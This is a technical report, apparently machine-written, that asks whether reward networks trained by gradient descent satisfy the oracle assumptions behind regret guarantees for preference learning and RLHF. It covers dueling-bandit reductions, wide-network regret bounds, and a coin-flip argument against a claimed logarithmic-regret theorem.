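# Can reward networks trained by gradient descent serve as the oracles that preference-learning guarantees assume?

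## What the guarantees assume and what a reward network is

In preference learning, a machine learning system learns what people want from comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. Comparisons are often easier to collect than scores, because someone who can't decide whether an answer deserves seven points or eight can usually tell which of two answers is better. Search engines, recommender systems and robots have learned from comparisons, and developers of chat assistants use them to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

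Theorists have proved that several preference-learning algorithms are efficient, meaning that they make few poor choices and run in polynomial time. Each algorithm passes a regression or maximum-likelihood problem to a subroutine, called an oracle, and the proof assumes that the oracle solves the problem well. A preference-learning reduction is an algorithm that turns any oracle of a stated kind into a method for choosing actions from pairwise comparisons. It is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when the oracle's own running time is ignored or treated as small. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), a paper on the closely related problem of learning from numerical rewards, describes this as the framework the field adopted in its search for fast algorithms.

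In practice, a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent on a nonconvex loss takes the oracle's place. No general theorem guarantees that such a network has the properties the proofs assume of the oracle. Researchers disagree about whether it has them anyway, and under what conditions.

### From comparisons to a reward network

A user types a question x into a system that has K candidate answers. The system shows two of them, a and b, and the user marks the better one. The system receives only this choice, not a grade for either answer.

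The usual model of the contest comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, r(x,a), and that the probability of a win depends on the difference of the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to one question changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a fitted score has no absolute meaning. It can be used to rank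 answers to the same question, but not to judge whether any of them is good.

A reward network is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score r_θ(x,a), where θ stands for all its weights. Engineers fit the weights so that score differences predict the recorded preferences. For a comparison in which answer w won and answer l lost, the log loss is

−log σ(r_θ(x,w) − r_θ(x,l)),

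which is small when the network scores the winner well above the loser. The total over all comparisons is the negative log-likelihood of the data under the Bradley-Terry model, and Zhao accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Stochastic gradient descent lowers this total step by step. At each step the training program draws a small batch of comparisons, computes the direction in weight space that would reduce the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a little way along it. If the network currently gives the winner probability s, the step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's with a force proportional to 1 − s. Comparisons that the network already predicts with confidence hardly move it, while confident mistakes move it a great deal.

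### Choosing which answers to show

A reward network only predicts, and the system must also decide which two answers to show next. The guarantees concern this choice. The standard formal setting is the contextual dueling bandit. In each round t, the learner receives a context (the question), chooses two of K actions (the answers), and observes which one wins. It has to show good answers while it learns, so it must balance answers it estimates to be good against answers whose comparison would be informative.

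Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, describe preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. The value f*(x)[a,b] is twice the probability that a beats b, minus one, so 1 means a always wins, −1 means it always loses and 0 is an even match. They measure failure by best-response regret. The regret in each round is the largest average margin by which any single answer would have beaten the two shown, and the total regret is the sum over all T rounds.

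Suppose, for example, that three answers have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and that the system shows the last two. The best reply is the top answer, which would beat the middle one by 0.46 and the worst one by 0.76 on the scale from −1 to 1, so the regret for the round is the average, 0.61. Showing the top answer twice would give zero regret but no information, because an answer always draws with itself.

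The definition does not require hidden rewards. Preferences may be cyclic, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, so that every fixed choice loses to another. The regret therefore averages over the learner's own random draws, and a learner that randomizes as in the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors has zero regret. If regret were measured on each realized pair instead, a learner could not in general keep it from growing in proportion to T.

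The system learns f* by searching a set of candidate functions F, such as all the functions that a network of a given shape can compute. Realizability is the assumption that F contains the true preference function or the true reward function. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without it, no method can guarantee best-response regret that grows more slowly than T. They also argue that the known techniques for oracle-efficient learning without realizability fail when the feedback consists of duels, but they leave open whether new techniques could work.

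### The online regression oracle

Their algorithm uses an online regression oracle to learn f*. In each round the oracle receives an input z (a question with a pair of answers), outputs a number ŷ, then receives the actual result y, which is 1 or −1, and incurs the squared loss (ŷ − y)². Its square-loss regret, Reg(T), is its total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single function in F, chosen in hindsight. The assumption is that, on every sequence of inputs and outcomes, Reg(T) stays below a known bound that grows more slowly than T. Under realizability, the sum over all rounds of (ŷ − f*)², the squared distance between the predictions and the truth, is then also at most Reg(T).

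Much of the requirement's strength comes from the words "every sequence." Ordinary statistical theory assumes that examples arrive independently from one fixed distribution, but in the question-answering system, the pairs shown depend on the predictor's outputs for earlier pairs. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, examined how far their similar proof could relax the requirement. If the questions arrive independently, the bound need not hold for arbitrary questions, but it must still hold when the actions depend on the past. They add that it is unclear how to build such an oracle from an offline one, which takes a finished dataset and returns the best-fitting function. According to *Taming the Monster Every Context*, the existing guarantees for offline oracles are for the narrower setting of independent contexts.

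Foster and Rakhlin designed SquareCB, which the dueling algorithm builds on, for a learner that picks a single action and observes its loss. SquareCB uses the oracle to predict the loss of each of the K actions. Every action except the one with the lowest predicted loss gets probability 1/(K + γ·gap), where gap is its predicted loss minus the lowest predicted loss and γ is a tuning constant. The action with the lowest predicted loss gets the remaining probability.

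The dueling version, MinMaxDB, follows the same plan with pairs. It asks the oracle to predict the result of every possible duel and collects the predictions in a K-by-K table Ŷ. Then it looks for a probability distribution p over answers that satisfies, for each answer i,

Σ_b Ŷ[i,b]·p[b] + 2/(γ·p[i]) ≤ 5K/γ.

The sum is the margin by which answer i should beat a random answer from p, so the condition prevents p from favoring answers that the oracle predicts will lose. The other term grows without limit as p[i] approaches zero, so every answer keeps some chance of appearing. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that a suitable p always exists and that a convex program finds it in time polynomial in K. The system draws two answers independently from p, shows them, and passes the result to the oracle.

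Their proof rests on an inequality for a single round. Whatever the true preferences are, the regret of p in that round is at most γ/4 times the oracle's expected squared error on the pair shown, plus 5K/γ. Summed over T rounds, this gives γ·Reg(T)/4 + 5KT/γ. The value of γ that balances the two terms yields the theorem:

best-response regret ≤ √(5·K·T·Reg(T)),

so long as T is at least 4K·Reg(T). With ten answers, a million rounds and an oracle whose excess loss totals 100, the bound is about 71,000, or 0.07 per round.

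The argument uses nothing about F except the oracle's bound, so the result is general, but it applies only where such an oracle exists. For a finite class, a method that keeps a weighted vote over all candidate functions achieves Reg(T) of order log|F|. For linear functions of d features, a classical forecaster achieves order d·log(T/d), and online gradient descent achieves order √T, which leads to regret of order K^(1/2)·T^(3/4).

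Foster and Rakhlin name neural networks among the classes a user might choose. For networks with suitably bounded weights and independent data, their results imply that some oracle attains the best possible growth rate, about T^(3/4). But the oracle in that proof takes a weighted vote over a finite collection of functions that approximates the whole class, and approximating the class within ε requires a number of functions exponential in 1/ε². The result shows that the data contain enough information to attain this rate, but it gives no reason to think that gradient descent extracts that information.

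### The maximum-likelihood oracle

Much RLHF theory uses a different subroutine, the maximum-likelihood oracle, which is closer to what engineers do. It takes a set of recorded comparisons and returns the reward function in the class that makes those comparisons most probable. With Bradley-Terry preferences, this is the function with the lowest total log loss.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze a linear reward, r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), where φ(x,a) is a known, fixed list of d numbers that describes a question and an answer, and θ holds the d weights to learn. For a language model, φ is usually the pretrained network with its last layer removed. The theory therefore covers training a new last layer on top of a frozen network. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the makers of InstructGPT, the OpenAI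 model that popularized the method, could train φ as well, and say they fix it to simplify the analysis.

In this setting the maximum-likelihood solution converges. With n comparisons, the typical error in its predicted score differences, averaged over the pairs in the data, is of order (1/γ)·√(d/n). Here γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the permitted range of score differences, not the tuning constant above. If differences can reach 4, the slope falls to about 0.018 and 1/γ is about 57, so the rate in n is good but the constant can be poor. The proof also holds, with an extra term ε, if the solver stops short of the optimum and returns weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum.

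Accurate estimates on the recorded pairs do not guarantee good choices. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which almost all the comparisons are of one pair and only one is of another pair. Choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward then loses at least 0.1 in expectation, however many comparisons are collected this way. Their remedy, pessimism, scores each answer by the lowest value consistent with the data, which lowers the scores of answers that rarely appear in the comparisons.

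For rewards that are nonlinear in the weights, they prove that the true weights minimize the log loss with unlimited data, so training has the right objective. With n comparisons, however, their error bound gains a term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as the weights change, and this term does not shrink as n grows. In 2023 they left open how to remove it. Even this weaker bound applies only to the exact minimizer, which a training run may never reach.

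Later guarantees for online RLHF, where the system gathers new comparisons as it learns, still assume the oracle and call it repeatedly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a simple loop. In each round, a question arrives independently from a fixed distribution. The system draws one answer from its current policy (its rule for producing answers) and another from a fixed reference policy, typically the language model before preference training, and records which wins. It then computes the exact maximizer of the likelihood over all comparisons so far, and uses it to derive the next policy by raising the probability of high-scoring answers relative to the reference. The objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference. Wu and colleagues show that regret on this objective grows only logarithmically in T, without any bonus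 for exploring uncertain answers, if the reward class is finite and contains the true reward. Their simulations support the theorem in linear problems with six actions, where finding the maximizer is easy, so they test the sampling rule but not the oracle.

Recent work still makes this assumption. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, sharpens the result by showing that if the best answer leads every alternative by a fixed margin under every candidate reward, the total loss from choosing the top-ranked answer stays bounded over any number of rounds. The theorem applies to what Kang calls exact greedy RLHF, which refits the reward in every round to an exact minimizer of the training loss. Kang requires the reward class to be compact and continuous, which neural networks with bounded weights and continuous activations can satisfy. These conditions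 ensure that a minimizer exists but don't provide a way to find it. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relies on maximum likelihood over a finite class that contains the true reward. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refits the reward each round by minimizing a regularized log loss, and states its guarantee for linear functions. For regression, *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) still assumes an online square-loss oracle over a finite class.

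| Algorithm | Oracle | Data | Must the solution be exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SquareCB, from Foster and Rakhlin | Online regression | Arbitrary contexts; actions depend on the past | No; small total squared error is enough |
| MinMaxDB, from Saha and Krishnamurthy | Online regression | Independent contexts, but the oracle's bound must hold on every sequence | No; a bound on Reg(T) is enough |
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood, from Zhu and colleagues | Maximum likelihood, linear rewards | Independent comparisons, gathered in advance | Nearly; a shortfall ε in the loss adds a term ε |
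| Greedy sampling, from Wu and colleagues | Maximum likelihood in every round | Independent contexts; one answer of each pair depends on the past | Yes, as stated |
| Exact greedy RLHF, from Kang | Maximum likelihood in every round | Independent contexts; both answers depend on the past | Yes, as stated |

The online regression oracle must handle whatever inputs arrive, but it does not have to find the best function. The maximum-likelihood oracle used by the greedy algorithms receives more orderly inputs, but must find a global optimum after each new comparison.

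### Where the problem is convex and where it is not

In their dueling theorem, Saha and Krishnamurthy score the oracle by squared error, while engineers train reward networks on log loss. This difference matters considerably for computation, even when the reward is linear.

Let s be the probability that the model gives to the answer that won. As a function of the score difference, the squared error (1 − s)² has curvature 2s(1 − s)²(3s − 1), which is negative whenever s is below one third, so the loss is not convex where the model is badly mistaken. At s = 0.01 its slope has size 0.02, so gradient descent barely corrects a confident error. The log loss −log s has curvature s(1 − s), which is always positive, and at s = 0.01 its slope has size 0.99. With a linear reward, the score difference is linear in the weights, so the total log loss is convex in them and every local minimum is a global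 one. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) states that the minimizer, where one exists, is unique if the feature vectors span the whole space, because the loss is then strictly convex.

*Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) shows that although squared loss on a sigmoid of a linear score is nonconvex, all its local minima are global when the data are independent and truly come from such a model. An online oracle, however, has to handle every data sequence, including those that violate these assumptions.

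It is easier to train on log loss and convert the guarantee afterwards. Foster and Rakhlin observe that their reduction needs only predictions close to the truth in total squared distance, and that a regret bound for log loss ensures this under realizability. *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (2023) proves that, for independent data that do not fit the sigmoid model exactly, minimizing log loss gives near-optimal squared error provided extreme inputs are rare.

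An efficient online oracle is available for linear scores. Foster and Rakhlin show that GLMtron keeps the total squared distance from the truth at order √T on any sequence of inputs, and that a second-order variant reduces this to order d·log T when the slope of the sigmoid stays away from zero. Since Saha and Krishnamurthy's theorem also requires only closeness to the truth, the same predictors can be used for duels.

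If a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only a linear last layer, ordinary, fast algorithms can serve as both kinds of oracle. The remaining assumption, realizability, then becomes a strong one, because the true reward must be a linear function of features fixed before the first comparison. If those features miss something users care about, no setting of the last layer can recover it.

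Training the whole network relaxes that claim but gives up convexity. The log loss is still convex in the scores, but the scores are no longer linear in the weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so a good setting of the weights has many equally good copies elsewhere in weight space. Halfway between two such copies, the swapped units are identical, so the network has in effect lost one of them and its loss is usually higher. A convex loss could never be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Without convexity, gradient descent may settle at a point where the slope is zero but the loss is not at its lowest.

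Disagreement about reward networks as oracles mixes three separate questions. The first is whether the assumption holds, that is, for which networks, data and starting weights gradient training reaches the accuracy a guarantee requires, and whether it does so on data generated by the learner's own choices. The second is what follows if the assumption fails. The bound √(5·K·T·Reg(T)) shows explicitly how a poor regression oracle weakens the guarantee, whereas a theorem about exact maximizers gives no bound, as it stands, for a network that falls slightly short. The third is whether the assumption leaves the hard part of learning from preferences to the oracle. A reduction can run in polynomial time apart from its oracle calls even when those calls have to solve the hard part. In that case, a proof of oracle-efficiency would leave open whether any efficient algorithm exists.

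## The case that very wide networks meet the assumption

Ordinary gradient descent provably meets the requirement on an online regression oracle when the network is very wide, with many units in each hidden layer, and the class it competes against contains only functions it can reach by moving its weights a limited distance. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any convex loss of bounded slope. The result holds for any sequence of inputs, even if the class does not contain the true function.

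### Why a wide network is nearly linear

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units. For an input x of length 1, it outputs

f(θ;x) = (1/√m) · Σ_r a_r·ψ(θ_r·x),

where θ_r is the weight vector of unit r, ψ is a smooth activation function and each a_r is 1 or −1. Chen and colleagues draw the weight vectors at random, hold the signs a_r fixed and train only the θ_r. They also arrange the units in pairs with equal starting weights and opposite signs, so the untrained network outputs zero for every input.

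Suppose training moves the weights a total distance R. If the m units share this movement equally, each one shifts by R/√m, which is tiny when m is large. The output can still change substantially because these small shifts add up. Let C bound both the slope of ψ and the rate at which that slope changes. One unit's shift changes the output by at most (1/√m)·C·(R/√m) = CR/m, so all m units together can change it by up to CR, however large m is.

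The departure from a straight line behaves differently, because it depends on the square of each shift. For one unit it is at most (1/√m)·(C/2)·(R/√m)², and the sum over m units is CR²/(2√m). As the network gets wider with R held fixed, it can change its output as much as before, but the output becomes an ever more nearly linear function of the weights:

f(θ;x) ≈ f(θ₀;x) + ∇f(θ₀;x)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights. The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(θ₀;x), one for each weight. The random start fixes these features before any data arrive. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime, after the quantity

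K(x,x′) = ∇f(θ₀;x)·∇f(θ₀;x′),

which measures how much training on x affects the prediction at x′. If the prediction at x is too low by e, a gradient step of size η on half the squared error raises the prediction at x′ by about η·e·K(x,x′).

### From near-linearity to a regret bound

If the output were exactly linear in the weights, squared loss and log loss would both be convex in them and would never fall below any of their tangent planes. Chen and colleagues call a loss ε-nearly convex if it never falls more than ε below its tangent planes. Two weight settings in a ball of radius R are at most 2R apart, so the departure from linearity between them is at most (C/(2√m))·(2R)² = 2CR²/√m. If the loss has slope at most L as a function of the output, then

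ε = 2CLR²/√m.

With C = L = 1 and R = 10, a layer of a million units gives ε = 0.2, and a layer of 100 million gives 0.02.

Online gradient descent takes one step after each example. If the step would carry the weights out of the ball, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest point inside. The regret proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights θ_t and the best weights in the ball, θ*. A step of size η along the negative gradient −g_t changes this squared distance by at most

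−2η·g_t·(θ_t − θ*) + η²·|g_t|²,

and moving back into the ball never increases it. By near-convexity, g_t·(θ_t − θ*) is at least the network's excess loss over θ* in that round, minus ε. A round with a large excess loss therefore brings the weights closer to θ*. The squared distance starts at R² or less and cannot become negative, so the total excess loss is limited. With gradients of length at most G = CL, summing over all rounds gives

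regret ≤ R²/(2η) + ηG²T/2 + εT,

and the choice η = R/(G√T) turns this into GR√T + εT. Chen and colleagues use steps that shrink over time, so the algorithm need not know T in advance, and their bound is

regret ≤ 3CLR√T + (2CLR²/√m)·T.

The theorem compares the network with the weight settings in the ball of radius R, called the comparator ball. The second term grows in proportion to T but shrinks as the network gets wider. A width of R²T reduces it to 2CLR√T, which is less than the first term. For R = 10 and T = 1 million rounds, that width is 100 million hidden units.

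The proof does not depend on where the inputs come from. The bound would hold even if an opponent inspected the current weights before choosing each input, so it covers data that the learner's own choices produce. The proof also works if gradient descent is replaced by any other algorithm with a regret bound for convex losses, including adaptive methods such as Adagrad.

A similar result holds for deep networks with the common ReLU activation, but it requires a much larger width. Chen and colleagues measure the richness of the class by its interpolation dimension, the largest k such that networks in the ball can fit any labels on any k sufficiently separated inputs. The main term of the regret grows as k³√T, and the term for non-convexity shrinks only as m^(−1/6). The theorem needs a width that grows as k³⁶. Even k = 10 gives 10³⁶ units before any constants, so the theorem proves that a sufficient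 width exists, but nobody could build a network that wide.

### What the bound gives for preferences

A reward network's log loss depends on the difference between two scores. The difference of two nearly linear functions is nearly linear, so the two-layer argument applies with C doubled. The slope of the log loss never exceeds 1. The log-loss regret is therefore at most 6CR√T + 4CR²T/√m.

If the ball also contains the true reward function, the expected total squared distance between predicted and true preferences (on a scale from −1 to 1) is at most twice the log-loss regret. Substituting this into Saha and Krishnamurthy's bound √(5·K·T·Reg(T)) gives decision regret of order √K·T^(3/4), the same rate as online gradient descent gives for linear functions.

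The guarantee is real but improves slowly. With ten answers, C = R = 1 and a network wide enough to make the second term negligible, the squared distance totals at most 12,000 after a million rounds. The bound on decision regret is then about 775,000, or 0.77 per round, where the worst possible value is 1. After 100 million rounds, it is about 0.24 per round. The per-round bound falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

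### A claim of logarithmic regret

In *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) set out to reduce regression regret from order √T to order log T. They work in the single-action setting of Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB reduction, which would turn log T regression regret into decision regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The stated result allows an adversary to choose the contexts and does not depend on the number of weights.

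That independence matters because the linearized network has as many features as weights. The classical forecaster for a linear model with d features already achieves regret of order d·log(T/d), but Deb and colleagues point out that this bound is useless for networks with far more weights than rounds. They look for a better bound in the shape of the loss instead.

Online gradient descent can achieve regret of order log T, with steps that shrink as 1/t, when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A wide network's loss on one example is not strongly convex. The label constrains only the output, which is one number, while the network may have millions of weights. A whole surface of weight settings therefore fits the label perfectly, and the loss is flat along that surface.

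Such a loss can still satisfy a weaker condition, quadratic growth: it exceeds its minimum by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance to the nearest minimizer, for some constant μ > 0. Deb and colleagues prove that if every round's loss is ε-nearly convex, has quadratic growth and has a unique minimizer, then

regret ≤ O((log T)/μ) + εT + 2·(total loss of the best weights in hindsight).

The proof uses the distances from the current weights and from the comparator to the minimizer of each round's loss. It needs a unique minimizer because both distances must be measured to the same point. The last term vanishes if some weights in the ball fit every label.

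To make the minimizer unique, Deb and colleagues perturb the output. They replace f(θ;x) with

f(θ;x) + c·s·(θ − θ₀)/m^(1/4),

where s is a vector of random signs, one for each weight, and c is a constant. The average of half the squared error over all sign vectors equals the original loss plus (c²/(2√m))·|θ − θ₀|². This extra term is a shallow bowl centered on the starting weights. The network's own downward curvature is also of order 1/√m, and a suitable c makes the bowl outweigh it.

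The number of sign vectors is exponential in the number of weights, so the algorithm draws S of them, about 8·log m, and averages the loss over those. The theorem applies to labels between 0 and 1, with half the squared error as the loss. It assumes that the matrix H of kernel values between all the contexts has smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀ > 0. For a ball of radius of order √T/λ₀ and a width that grows at least as fast as T⁵, regret against the ball is O(log T), except with probability of order 1/T⁴. A companion theorem gives the same rate for log loss.

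### A check with coin flips

A short calculation shows that the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The calculation is original to this report, and the reader can repeat it.

Suppose T contexts all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Before the first round, a fair coin toss sets each context's label to 0 or 1, and each context is then shown once. The labels are a fixed function of the contexts, so realizability in Deb and colleagues' sense holds. The kernel condition, which they note requires only that no two contexts overlap, also holds. Under the usual scaling of random weights, a very wide network gives every pair of these contexts the same kernel value, so the smallest eigenvalue of H doesn't shrink as T grows.

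Earlier labels carry no information about the next coin toss. A prediction ŷ has loss ŷ²/2 if the label is 0 and (1 − ŷ)²/2 if it is 1. The average of these two losses is smallest at ŷ = 1/2, where it equals 1/8. Every learner, neural or not, therefore has an expected total loss of at least T/8.

The comparator does far better, because Deb and colleagues prove that the ball contains weights that fit any T labels between 0 and 1 exactly. They also prove that, at the width they require, the perturbation adds only a bounded amount to the total loss of those weights. So expected regret is at least T/8 minus a constant. After a million rounds that is about 125,000, while the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. A constant inside the O(·) could cover this difference for one value of T, but not for every T. The small failure probability can't account for the difference either, because losses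 stay bounded inside the ball, so such rare failures add almost nothing to the average.

The same test contradicts a stronger remark in the preprint, that the learner's own total loss is O(log T). It also contradicts the decision bound. Suppose the learner has two actions per round, each with a new perpendicular context and a loss of 0 or 1 set by its own fair coin. The learner's expected loss is 1/2 per round whichever action it picks. The better action's expected loss is 1/4, because both losses are 1 only a quarter of the time. Every learner therefore has expected regret of T/4, but the theorem's bound grows only as √T.

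### Where the proof falls short

The gap in the 2023 preprint's proof is in the step from the average over all sign vectors to the average over S of them. The proof fixes one direction in weight space and shows that, with high probability over the random signs, the averaged loss curves upward along it. This works for any direction chosen before the signs are drawn, but strong convexity requires upward curvature in all directions at once, including those that depend on the signs.

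S sign vectors cannot provide upward curvature in every direction, because each adds it along only one, the gradient of its perturbed output. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 1,101,000 weights, and the rule for S gives 56 sign vectors. The perturbed outputs therefore provide no upward curvature in at least 1,100,944 independent directions. Fitting a label requires all 56 perturbed outputs to equal it, which gives 56 equations in more than a million unknowns. The solutions again form a large surface, so the proof does not establish a unique minimizer.

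More sign vectors could make the minimizer unique, but that would not repair the theorem, because the curvature in most directions would still be only of order 1/√m. That is too weak for quadratic growth around the minimizer with a constant μ. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that a proof based on this curvature alone would multiply the log T by about √m, which is far larger than T at the widths they need.

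The coin flips also rule out any repair. Suppose every round's loss had a unique minimizer and quadratic growth with constant μ, and some weights fit all the labels almost perfectly. Then, by quadratic growth, the minimizer for nearly every round would be close to those weights. A single label would almost determine the weights that predict all the others, which is impossible when the labels are independent coin flips.

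These proof details come from the preprint. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference the following year as Deb, Ban and colleagues (2024), *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, and its abstract starts from the same √K·T^(3/4) baseline. The coin-flip calculation doesn't depend on the proof, so it applies to any version of the theorem with the same assumptions and conclusion.

### Which functions the oracle can learn

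The √T bound of Chen and colleagues passes the check because it depends explicitly on the radius R. In the linearized model, the shortest weight movement that produces outputs y on the T contexts has squared length yᵀH⁻¹y. For coin-flip labels on perpendicular contexts, this squared length grows in proportion to T, so the ball needs a radius of order √T. With R = √T, the term 3CLR√T becomes 3CLT. A bound proportional to T doesn't guarantee learning, because always predicting 1/2 also gives a loss proportional to T.

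A useful guarantee therefore needs a target that stays within a fixed or slowly growing distance as more contexts arrive. If h lists the target function's values on the contexts, that distance is √(hᵀH⁻¹h), the function's kernel norm on those contexts. Chen and colleagues state their two-layer theorem in a closely related form, comparing the network with every function whose norm in a space of random features is at most D. A ball of radius D then suffices for a network with one output, with an approximation error that shrinks as 1/√m.

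A function has a small norm for its size if its values across the contexts lie along eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues. To fit a pattern of unit size along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100, the weights must move a distance of 0.1. If the eigenvalue is 0.01, they must move 10, a hundred times as far. A reward that changes gradually as the network's initial features change can be learned with little weight movement. If users care about a detail that barely affects those features, the reward may lie far outside any ball for which the bound is informative.

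So wide networks provide a provable online oracle for functions of small kernel norm. Within that class the result is strong, because it holds on every input sequence and concerns an ordinary training algorithm. But the infinite-width kernel depends only on the architecture and on how the starting weights are drawn, so training doesn't improve it. Zhao cautions that theorems about this regime, known as lazy training, may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features.

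### Duels with a neural reward

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) applies the same regime directly to preferences. A wide ReLU network learns the reward from Bradley-Terry comparisons, and the analysis bounds the error of the trained network itself, without using a separate oracle theorem.

In each round, the algorithm trains the network by gradient descent on all the comparisons so far. The objective is the log loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)·|θ − θ₀|², for moving the weights away from their starting values. The first answer shown has the highest estimated reward. The second maximizes the estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about how it compares with the first. The bonus is large when the gradient features of the two answers differ in a direction that earlier comparisons have rarely tested. A variant draws a random reward for each answer, with a spread that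 reflects the same uncertainty, and shows the answer with the highest draw.

The analysis assumes that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, that inputs have length 1, and that the kernel matrix H of all TK question-answer pairs has smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀ > 0. It also requires a positive lower bound κ on the slope of the sigmoid, which is about 0.105 here because rewards in this range differ by at most 2. Under these assumptions, if the network's width exceeds a polynomial in T, K, 1/λ₀ and other quantities, the error in every estimated reward difference is at most the uncertainty bonus plus a term of order 1/T. Verma and colleagues point out that this guarantee also applies to the reward models used in RLHF. However, the error bound is loose for pairs unlike any in the data.

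They measure regret as the best answer's reward minus the average reward of the two answers shown. Their bound on its total is, up to logarithmic factors,

(√d̃/κ + B·√(λ/κ)) · √(T·d̃).

Here B is an upper bound on √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), so the kernel norm of the true reward appears again. The new quantity d̃ is the effective dimension,

d̃ = log det(I + (κ/λ)·H′),

where H′ combines the differences in gradient features over every possible pair of answers in every round. The log-determinant adds up log(1 + κ·v/λ) over the eigenvalues v of H′. Directions in which the data vary a lot contribute noticeably, and directions in which they hardly vary contribute almost nothing. The effective dimension thus roughly counts the independent directions that the comparisons could explore, and it can be far smaller than the number of weights.

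The first part of the bound grows as d̃·√T, so Verma and colleagues need d̃ to grow more slowly than √T, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee sublinear regret. If d̃ grows only logarithmically, the regret bound is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, much better than the T^(3/4) of the general reduction.

Deb and colleagues question whether bounds of this type are informative for adversarial contexts. They show that the regret bounds of two earlier algorithms, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, can grow at least linearly in T. Both algorithms learn from numerical rewards, and their bounds depend on a similar effective dimension. The result does not show that the algorithms' actual regret grows this fast, and it is separate from the flawed log T theorem.

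The assumption about λ₀ causes this. If all TK eigenvalues of H are at least λ₀, then log det(I + H/λ) is at least TK·log(1 + λ₀/λ), which is proportional to T when λ₀ and λ are fixed. Deb and colleagues show that the bound for NeuralTS is at least T^(3/2)·K·λ₀/(2 + λ₀), whatever the rewards are.

The same reasoning applies to the dueling algorithm. Its definition of d̃ implies

d̃ ≥ T(K − 1)·log(1 + κKλ₀/λ).

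With two answers, κ = 0.105 and λ₀ = λ = 1, this is about 0.19·T. After 10,000 rounds, d̃ is at least 1,900, while √T is 100. For fixed λ, the bound can be sublinear only if λ₀ shrinks faster than 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. A larger λ reduces d̃ but increases the term B·√(λ/κ). Both B and d̃ are large for perpendicular contexts with coin-flip rewards. This is appropriate because no algorithm can learn such rewards.

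The bound is informative when new questions and answers largely repeat combinations of features that the network has already encountered and the reward depends on those combinations. Real questions may well have this structure, but it has to be measured on the kernel of the network in use. Verma and colleagues' experiments support their theory on synthetic problems but do not include that measurement for language-model data. The exact uncertainty bonus is also hard to compute, because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per weight. For a network with a million weights, that matrix has a trillion entries.

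## The case that gradient descent learns the right features on well-behaved data

The guarantees for very wide networks rely on features fixed at their random initialization, and learning with fixed features takes many examples in high dimensions. According to *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024), it takes about d^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q in d dimensions this way. For a polynomial of degree four in 1,000 dimensions, that is 10¹² examples, even if the polynomial depends on a single direction in the input. A network that first finds this direction could learn the polynomial from about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

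A second group of theorems proves that gradient descent learns the right features when the inputs are drawn independently from a simple distribution and the target has a simple hidden structure. These theorems do not cover arbitrary data sequences.

### One hidden direction

In a single-index model, the reward depends on the input through one number:

r*(x) = g(θ*·x).

Here x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, θ* is an unknown vector of length 1, and the link function g turns the amount of the hidden feature, θ*·x, into a reward. For a question-answering system, x would represent a question and its answer, and θ*·x might measure how directly the answer addresses the question. A multi-index model has several hidden directions instead of one.

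A hidden unit whose weight vector w has length 1 has learned the feature when its overlap m = w·θ* is close to 1. A random start gives an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Whether gradient descent learns the feature then depends on how strongly the data push this small overlap upward.

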